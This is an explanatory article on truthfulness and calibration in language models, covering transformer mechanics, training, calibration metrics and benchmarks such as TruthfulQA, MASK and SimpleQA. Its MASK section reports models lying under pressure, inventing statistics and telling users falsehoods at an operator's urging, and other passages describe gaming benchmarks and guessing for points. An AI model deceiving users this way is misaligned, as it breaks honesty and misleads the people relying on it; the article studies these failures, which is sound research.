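# Truthfulness and calibration in language models: what comes from the architecture and what from training

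## What do truthfulness and calibration mean for a language model?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by drawing one continuation after another according to those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Truthfulness is about whether a model's statements are true. Calibration is about whether its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

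Nearly all of today's language models are transformers that were first trained to predict text, but they differ a good deal in how often they state falsehoods and how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. Their shared architecture cannot explain these differences, though it might explain faults they have in common.

### From a question to a drawn word

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer now underlies "essentially all" large language models in use, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Australia?"

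The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are mostly word fragments and short common words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that fragments are used because single letters make the sequence very long, while whole words need a huge vocabulary and leave no way to handle a new word. The model looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because word order would otherwise be lost.

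The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, computes three new vectors from the vector at each position, called a query, a key and a value. For each position, it multiplies the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, scales the results and turns them into weights that add up to one. It then adds up the values at those positions using these weights, so the vector at the question mark can take in information from "capital" and "Australia". The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each part adds its result to the existing vector.

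After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores s into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The scores in the table are invented, and the example is simplified so that each city is a single token and only three candidates matter. Temperature is an adjustable number that the scores are divided by before softmax.

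| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 88% | 71% | 55% |
| Sydney | 4 | 12% | 26% | 33% |
| Melbourne | 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 12% |

At temperature 1, the program draws a token from the model's distribution. As the temperature approaches zero, it always picks the most likely token, and at very high temperatures all tokens become nearly equally likely. Picking tokens by a rule like this is called decoding, and some rules also discard unlikely candidates before the draw. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the computation of the probabilities is deterministic and only the draw is random. The program then adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

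The 71% is the probability of a piece of text, and it measures confidence in an answer only where the token settles the answer. A reply could also open with "The", which doesn't settle it. Most current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The probability of "Canberra" then depends on that reasoning, and a second run with different reasoning can give a different figure.

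### How training sets the weights

The architecture determines which matrix multiplications happen. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers in the matrices, and they stay fixed while people use the model. A model has billions to trillions of weights, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026).

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more from the web, books and code. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training program computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. With the temperature-1 figures above, the penalty is 0.35 if the page continues with "Canberra" and 1.35 if it continues with "Sydney". The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The formula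 does not take into account whether the text is true. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes, statements in the training text are not labeled true or false, so a page that names the wrong capital counts as much as a page that names the right one.

The result is a base model. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a completion machine. In Lambert's example, a base model given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

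Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, with the same logarithmic penalty as before. Preference training starts from comparisons. People, or nowadays often other models, see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, a network that gives each response a score r such that

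P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

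In the last kind of training, a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Lambert describes a shift in computing effort towards this method and, in 2026, towards training on longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Pretraining scores the probability that the model gave to each token. Later training with a simple right-or-wrong check scores only the response the model produced, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model had given it a probability of 51% or 99%.

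### Five places a false answer can come from

Now suppose the chatbot answers "Sydney". Researchers usually sort the causes of such errors into three categories, but they define the categories differently. Huang and colleagues use data, training and inference (running the finished model). *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses the same three and puts weaknesses of the architecture under training, whereas *HIDE and Seek* (2025) lists data, architecture and inference. The popular contrast between architecture and training is coarser still. It groups the objective, the data and post-training under "training" and leaves out decoding. Counting these four separately, along with architecture, gives five possible causes.

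The architecture may be unable to compute the right answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate this with the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone in both cases. If both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however good its training.

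The training objective may reward something other than truth. Pretraining rewards a close fit to the distribution of text, and where facts follow no pattern, as with strangers' birthdays, a model can fit the text well and still invent dates. The data may also contain the error, since many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia and some web pages repeat the mistake. In post-training, graders may prefer a firm answer to an admission of doubt, or a test may give points for a guess and none for "I don't know". Decoding may also sample a wrong answer with a probability of 26%, even when the model's most probable answer is correct.

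These causes combine. Sampling can produce "Sydney" only if the weights gave it some probability, and that probability has a cause of its own. To tell the causes apart, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other four constant.

Next-token prediction is a training objective, a rule for scoring the model during training. It is not part of the transformer, although treating it as such is the most common mistake in separating architecture from training. Phuong and Hutter describe two early model families with similar layers: GPT learned to predict the next token, and BERT learned to restore words that had been blanked out. The comparison is imperfect because BERT's attention also covers later tokens, but newer systems that generate text support the same point. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a "vanilla Transformer" to fill in masked tokens.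 *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps this method, which picks a masking rate at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with that probability, and trains the network to recover all the hidden ones. Conversely, a trigram model predicts the next word without a transformer.

The claim that a language model errs because it is a transformer is different from the claim that it errs because it predicts the next word. Kalai and colleagues trace errors to the fitting of a language distribution itself, so their theory of hallucination relies on neither claim, though they grant that a particular architecture can add more errors.

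### Truthful, honest, accurate, calibrated

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give definitions short enough to write as logic, for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system is therefore truthful if it is also undeluded, but not if it has false beliefs. In practice, honesty, freedom from delusion and truthfulness all come in degrees, since anyone who makes many statements is sometimes wrong.

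Whether a language model has beliefs is open to dispute. As a working definition, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A lie is a statement that conflicts with this belief and is meant to make someone accept the statement as true. The paper uses "accuracy" to mean that a model's beliefs match the truth, which Evans and colleagues call being undeluded. Elsewhere, "accuracy" usually means the share of questions a model answers correctly, and calibration compares confidence with accuracy in that sense.

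A model can have some of these properties without the others. If a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, and also gives directions to Sydney when asked the way to the capital, its error is honest. A second model answers "Canberra" to a plain question but, when told to write sales copy for Sydney flats, tells buyers they will be living in the capital. Its belief is accurate, but its statement is a lie. A third model, asked for a stranger's birthday, guesses 10 September without any evidence and happens to be right. The statement is true, but it does not express a belief, so it is not honest by the definition above. A fourth model gets 80 of 100 questions right but gives 99% confidence for every answer, so it is fairly accurate but badly overconfident.

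A model can also be calibrated without being accurate. A model that guesses birthdays at random and reports a confidence of 1 in 365 each time is almost perfectly calibrated, even though almost all its guesses are wrong. "Hallucination", the common word for a plausible but false statement by a model, can refer to several of these cases, because it describes the output and doesn't specify the cause.

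Researchers disagree about whether to focus on truthfulness or honesty. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard because an inspector can check a statement against the world without any theory of machine belief. A rule that demands only honesty would permit a system to state a falsehood that it believes because training rewarded saying it. Checking truthfulness requires someone to know the truth, so Evans and colleagues target "negligent" falsehoods, those a system of its time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. Ren and colleagues object that tests of truthfulness mostly measure knowledge. A model that has learned more facts scores higher even if it is just as ready to lie, so a better score does not show whether training changed what the model knows or what it is willing to say.

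Unlike all of these, calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than a single one. Kalai and colleagues borrow the standard illustration from the statistician Philip Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Matching the average forecast to the overall frequency of rain is not enough. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who announces 90% before each dry day and 10% before each wet one has the correct average of 50% but is badly calibrated. For a language model, the forecast can come from the token probabilities, from how often repeated samples agree, or from a figure written in the model's output, and these can differ.

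### Not knowing and declining

A system that never states anything is perfectly truthful and honest by the definitions above, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. Any measure of truthfulness therefore has to deal with answers that a model withholds, and models withhold them for unrelated reasons. Take two requests:

- What did the baker nearest the harbour gate of Pompeii eat on the morning Vesuvius erupted?
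- Write a text message that will make my former girlfriend think someone is watching her house.

No record answers the question about the baker, so a model should say that nobody knows. A model could easily write the message, but it should decline because the message would harm the woman who receives it. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abstention from safety refusal. A model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer because evidence is missing, the premise is false, the problem is underspecified, or the question is beyond the model's knowledge. Safety refusal occurs when a model declines a harmful or disallowed request even though it may be able to comply.

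Usage of the term "abstention" varies. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use it for every kind of non-answer, but they distinguish the reasons by rating three things: whether the query has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response agree with human values. A zero on any of these means no answer. The baker example scores zero on answerability, while the threatening message example passes on answerability and confidence but fails on values.

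Developers' own rules make the same distinction between not knowing an answer and withholding it to prevent harm. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) rules for how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the remedies for factual errors and reserves "refusal or safe completion" for certain categories of harmful instruction. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to weigh the probability, severity and breadth of a possible harm against the benefits of helping. These considerations about harm do not include whether the model knows the answer. Anthropic also warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice.

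A model may decline a request because it doesn't know the answer or because answering could cause harm. "I can't help with that" fits either case, and both reasons can apply at once, as when someone asks how to make a poison that the model never learned to make. A count of how often a model declines therefore combines caution about facts with caution about harm.

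## How is calibration measured?

To measure calibration, we need to know the model's confidence in each answer, as a number between 0 and 1, and whether the answer was right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 of them right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. Its overall accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%.

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the 0.6 answers lie on it, but the 0.9 answers lie well below it, at a height of 0.7, so the model is overconfident on those answers. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence. Real confidences take many values, so researchers first sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin.

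### Four scores for the same 200 answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf_b is its average confidence. For the example, ECE = ½ · |0.7 − 0.9| + ½ · |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10. Some benchmarks use the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight and comes to 0.14 in the example.

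A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidences are no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a second model gives the same 200 answers, each with a confidence of 0.65. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is 0. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this constant predictor in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration is not enough by itself.

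The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average is 0.25 for the 0.9 answers and 0.24 for the 0.6 answers, which makes 0.245 overall. Grouping the answers by confidence splits this number into three parts, with acc standing for overall accuracy:

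Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ_b (n_b / N)(conf_b − acc_b)² = 0.02
- Resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N)(acc_b − acc)² = 0.0025
- Uncertainty = acc(1 − acc) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall 65%, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the proportion of answers that are right. The constant model has zero reliability and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.2275. This is better than the first model's score, even though the constant model's confidences contain less information, because the first model's resolution is too small to offset its miscalibration.

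Log loss applies the logarithmic penalty from pretraining to the question of whether an answer is right:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ_i [y_i ln c_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − c_i)]

The first model's log loss is 0.719, which is worse than the 0.693 a forecaster would get by giving 0.5 to everything. Its Brier score is slightly better than that forecaster's (0.245 against 0.25). The two measures rank them differently because of the model's 30 wrong answers at 0.9, each of which has a log loss of 2.3. A wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite log loss.

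Both scores are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected Brier penalty for stating confidence c is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7. ECE lacks this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 guide to fast decision models, therefore recommends the calibration part of a proper score over ECE.

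Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 pairs, and 4,500 are ties, so AUROC = (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100 = 0.555, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

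| Confidences on the same 200 answers | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 every time | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 relabelled as 0.7 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.555 |

The last row shows that some miscalibration is easy to repair. Anyone with enough marked answers can find that this model is right 70% of the time when it gives 0.9, and relabel 0.9 as 0.7. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the confidences, which the relabelling preserves. Relabelling can't help the model that always gives 0.65, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

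### Three sources of confidence

The formulas work with any number between 0 and 1, and researchers get that number in three main ways.

Measuring confidence from token probabilities requires access to the model's output distribution, which companies often withhold for commercial models. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, the product of the token probabilities shrinks with length. Fifty tokens at 0.98 each give 0.36. A geometric mean removes the effect of length, but it is no longer the probability of the answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by showing the model its own proposed answer, asking whether it was true, and using the probability of "True" as the confidence. This gave early evidence that models can assess their own answers.

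To measure agreement, researchers ask the model the same question ten times or more, with the temperature above zero, and group the replies that mean the same thing. If seven of ten replies give Canberra as the answer, in whatever wording, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. This takes at least ten times as much computation as a single run, and usually requires another model to judge which replies match. The method also assumes, as Matta and colleagues spell out, that the spread of a model's samples reflects its uncertainty about the world. If a model repeats the same mistake in every run, its measured confidence in that answer is 1.

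Stated confidence requires only a prompt that asks for a number, so it works with any chatbot. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They found these probabilities better calibrated than sampling-based estimates of the models' conditional probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, describe later studies with different results. One found token probabilities better than stated confidence for less common questions, and another found agreement better.

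The same model can be calibrated by one of these measures and badly miscalibrated by another. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. Llama-3.2-3B got 23% right, and its ECE was 0.085 by token probability and 0.625 by stated confidence. All five main models had a higher ECE by stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, though on easier tests the difference was small or went the other way.

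Token probability, agreement between runs and stated confidence measure different things, so they need not match. A token probability depends on the reasoning before it, so if a model settles on option B halfway through, the letter B at the end will have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was weak. Müller, Popovič and colleagues observed this in two families of reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral (*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, 2026). Two others, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, weighed several options in their reasoning, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. Agreement compares separate runs, so it can reveal uncertainty that disappears within each run. A stated confidence is itself generated text, and a model can learn to write "95%" regardless of how likely its answer is to be right.

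Müller and colleagues compared the methods on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and among instruction-tuned models it did not correlate with accuracy. The theory of calibration at the level of meaning predicts some advantage for agreement, but these tasks also favour agreement because the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, which are easy to group.

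Matta and colleagues got a less favorable result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion weights, agreement had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for the probability of "True". Agreement was still far from calibrated, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.251, though this was much better than 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for the probability of "True". Agreement also broke a basic rule of probability in 31% of two-step questions, where the model had more confidence in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step with the first already supplied.

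Studies disagree partly because they compute token probabilities differently. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changing only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Average ECE barely changed (0.309 and 0.308), because most models went from underconfident to overconfident. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. A finding that one of these measures is better than the other therefore means little unless the study gives the full prompt.

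### What recent models score

Most evidence on the leading commercial models concerns stated confidence, and it is some months behind the newest releases. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Some could be answered only by someone who was present, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst at 0.367. Guessing at random with a confidence of 25% gives 0.1875, and five models scored worse.

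One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 0.705 would have scored 0.208, about 0.10 worse than the volunteer's actual confidences. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, so a constant 0.827 would have scored 0.143, only 0.04 worse than its actual confidences. Much of Gemini's good score therefore comes from knowing more answers.

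Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had later models answer 41 finance questions from a folder of documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. The average was 98.5%, and 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale:

| Fable 5's stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
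|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 60–79 | 5 | 71% | 80% |
| 80–89 | 20 | 86% | 65% |
| 90–100 | 97 | 95% | 95% |

With these four bins, ECE is about 0.05 for Fable 5 and 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a reliability diagram, Fable 5's largest group is on the diagonal and the 80–89 group is well below it. The test is small, and Sánchez found that its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of how they were written, which makes any model look more overconfident than it is.

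Calibration also varies by subject and by whether the model gives its confidence before or after solving a problem. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.341 on logic problems when it gave its confidence beforehand and 0.472 when it gave it afterwards, while its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Working through the problems made the model more confident but didn't make its confidence more informative. In other cases, asking for confidence afterwards often helped. Both Sonnet and GPT-5.4 had lower calibration error on trivia than on logic.

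Stronger models are not always better calibrated. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 had the second-best performance but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13, although its accuracy was only 41%.

### How a calibration score can mislead

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose 80 of the 0.6 answers in the example had been right instead of 60. The model would be underconfident by 0.2 on that half of the answers and overconfident by 0.2 on the other half, for an ECE of 0.20. A single bin holding all the answers would have an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.75, so the ECE would be 0. Narrow bins can make a model look miscalibrated when it isn't, because each bin holds fewer answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model will show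 an average gap of about 0.04 by chance in a bin of 100 answers at 0.6, and about 0.12 in a bin of ten. In practice, the choice of bins may matter less than other choices. Kim and Kang found that switching between ways of estimating ECE changed their comparison by at most 0.027, a tenth of the effect of changing the prompt.

A model's measured calibration depends on the question set. Suppose a model gives 65% confidence on each of 200 questions and gets 70% right in one half and 60% in the other. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 on the full set but 0.05 on either half. The effect is stronger in real models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.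 When they guessed a person's age at death, they gave an average probability of 34% to being within one year, but the true probability was under 10%. The likely reason is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence, so choosing harder questions can make a model look overconfident.

How the two measures compare can also depend on language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated on exam questions in English. In African languages, stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probability.

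Accuracy affects both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q and gets a share a of them right, its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Two models that always give 0.9 and get 60% and 80% right have ECEs of 0.30 and 0.10. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the second model looks better calibrated only because it gets more answers right. They compared pairs of open models after matching their accuracy in three different ways. In about 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of the three matching methods reversed the ECE ranking.

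The objection is sound if ECE is meant to measure self-knowledge. But for a user deciding whether to believe a stated 90%, the second model's confidence is closer to its actual accuracy. Reweighting a model's answers to match another model's accuracy can also create calibration error. A model that always gives 0.8 confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to match another model's 60% accuracy would give it an ECE of 0.20.

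**Multiple choice and free answers.** In a multiple-choice test, confidence can be read from the probability of a single token and the answer is easy to mark, but the format can make confidence look more stable than it is. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for a letter, the effect of changing the prompt on ECE became small in four of their five models. Researchers also have to decide whether the probabilities of the listed letters should add up to one. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this decision alone changed ECE by 0.149 on average. With free answers, researchers have to decide which wordings count as correct. A stricter rule lowers accuracy without changing the confidences, so it makes an overconfident model look worse calibrated and an underconfident one look better calibrated.

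**Declined questions.** Suppose the model in the example declines half of the questions it would have answered correctly at 0.9 confidence and half of those it would have answered wrongly at 0.9. It now gives 150 answers, and its ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.067, even though its confidence in each remaining answer is unchanged. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, so a score computed only on answered questions would cover a different set of questions for each model.

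ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep declined questions in the score, treating each as a random guess with 25% confidence. Leaving them out, they argue, would flatter models that refuse the hard ones. Their rule has odd results of its own. Most refusals occurred when the benchmark asked for a particular word from a well-known book, and models declined mainly on copyright grounds, so the score treats a refusal on policy grounds as ignorance. A refusal also has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which means that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have halved its score by refusing everything. Some benchmarks score abstention separately. Any calibration score should at least come with the share of questions the model answered.

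Replies are also lost when a program cannot find a confidence in them. With one wording of the prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a number from fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's replies on three of five tests. An average over those few replies would describe a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

### Should benchmarks report calibration beside accuracy?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that evaluations should report calibration alongside accuracy. If two models are both right 90% of the time, but only one is less confident when it is wrong, that model is more useful. Most benchmarks already mark answers as right or wrong, so measuring calibration only requires a confidence for each answer, and reporting it only requires another column in the results table. They checked the technical reports and model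 cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration, although the GPT-4 report had. They want leaderboards to include calibration and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method.

Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, already reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Two models with accuracies of about 46.5% have root-mean-square calibration errors of 20 and 51 percentage points, a difference that a ranking by accuracy would miss. The leaderboard gives no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The questions were also heavily selected, since contributors could submit one only if several leading models of the time failed to answer it correctly. High overconfidence on these questions therefore doesn't show how overconfident a model would be on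 ordinary ones.

Other 2026 work suggests that adding a single column for ECE is not enough. Matta and colleagues' constant predictor would get a perfect score in that column, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it would partly repeat the accuracy column. Kim and Kang ask for a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE, along with the full prompt and the marking rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not show whether the confidence scores themselves are meaningful. Whether that matters depends on the use. A hospital that sends the least certain tenth of answers to a doctor needs only the right ranking, while one that weighs the risk of acting on a single answer needs a reliable probability. Calibration is still worth reporting, but accuracy, a proper score and AUROC together would give a reader much more information than ECE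 alone.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that researchers cannot yet measure calibration for essays, summaries and other long replies. Many different replies may be acceptable, and a single reply can mix true and false statements, so researchers must first decide what counts as "the answer" before they can measure the model's confidence in it.

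## How is truthfulness measured, and how do current models score?

Truthfulness tests measure different kinds of falsehood. TruthfulQA uses questions that many people answer incorrectly. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test knowledge of facts that few people know, and MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to. The tests also differ in how they score "I don't know", which can be enough to reverse a ranking.

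### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. A model answers in a few sentences, and people judge whether the answer is true. They also judge whether it is informative, since a model could otherwise do well with empty replies. The best model at the time, from the GPT-3 generation, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

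That last result points to the training data and an objective that rewards imitation, rather than to a weak architecture. If the architecture were too weak to compute the right answers, larger networks of the same design should have done better. But a larger network fits its training text more closely, including the misconceptions in it. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning with some other objective was a more promising route to truthfulness than scale alone.

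TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, which pairs one true answer with four or five false ones. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain how it went wrong. The original procedure never showed the options to the model. It computed the probability of each answer after the question and took the highest. Many testers now show all the options at once and ask for a choice, so the model can compare them. Unfortunately, many of the false answers are paraphrases of each other, because they began as reference answers for marking free replies. An invented item shows the problem:

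- It stays in your stomach for seven years.
- Your body needs seven years to digest it.
- It sits in your gut for years.
- It leaves your body within days.

Some multiple-choice questions can be answered from the options alone. If only one of four options can be right and the first three are either all true or all false, the last must be the answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, compared with about 20% for random guessing.

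Lin, Evans and Chua then released a version with two options per question, but it has surface cues too. *Judging by the Cover* describes a program that looks for such cues and removes pairs until it can barely tell true answers from false ones, which left only 476 of 790 pairs. The ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same on the smaller set, so the cues seem to distort the scores more than the ranking. Multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores still need to be reported with the version used.

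### Statements against a model's own beliefs

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that believes a myth from one that repeats it knowing it is false. To separate these cases in MASK, Ren and colleagues question the model twice, once neutrally to establish its belief and once in a situation where a false statement would be convenient. A mistaken belief lowers the model's accuracy score but not its honesty score.

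*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples. Some prompts give the model a motive to deny a well-documented fact. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation, and some test whether it maintains a falsehood it has already told. In one group, the operator's instructions contain the true facts but encourage the model to tell the user something else. These examples need no separate question about what the model believes, because the prompt contains the facts.

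Larger models had more accurate beliefs in these tests but were no more honest. Most leading models did well on truthfulness benchmarks, yet they often lied under pressure. The results date from early 2025, several model generations ago, but they show that knowing more doesn't by itself make a model's statements match its beliefs. Safety training could raise a model's honesty score simply by making it decline more of the prompts, because a model that declines to write disinformation hasn't lied.

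### Short facts and withheld answers

SimpleQA asks short questions with a single right answer and sorts replies into right, wrong and not attempted. Kalai and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show why all three figures matter:

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When it answers, it is right 24% of the time, against 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Subtracting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking, with o4-mini scoring 20.3 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini 20.7.

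### Why ordinary grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why hallucinations survive post-training, whereas their theorem on pretraining concerns how hallucinations arise. Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

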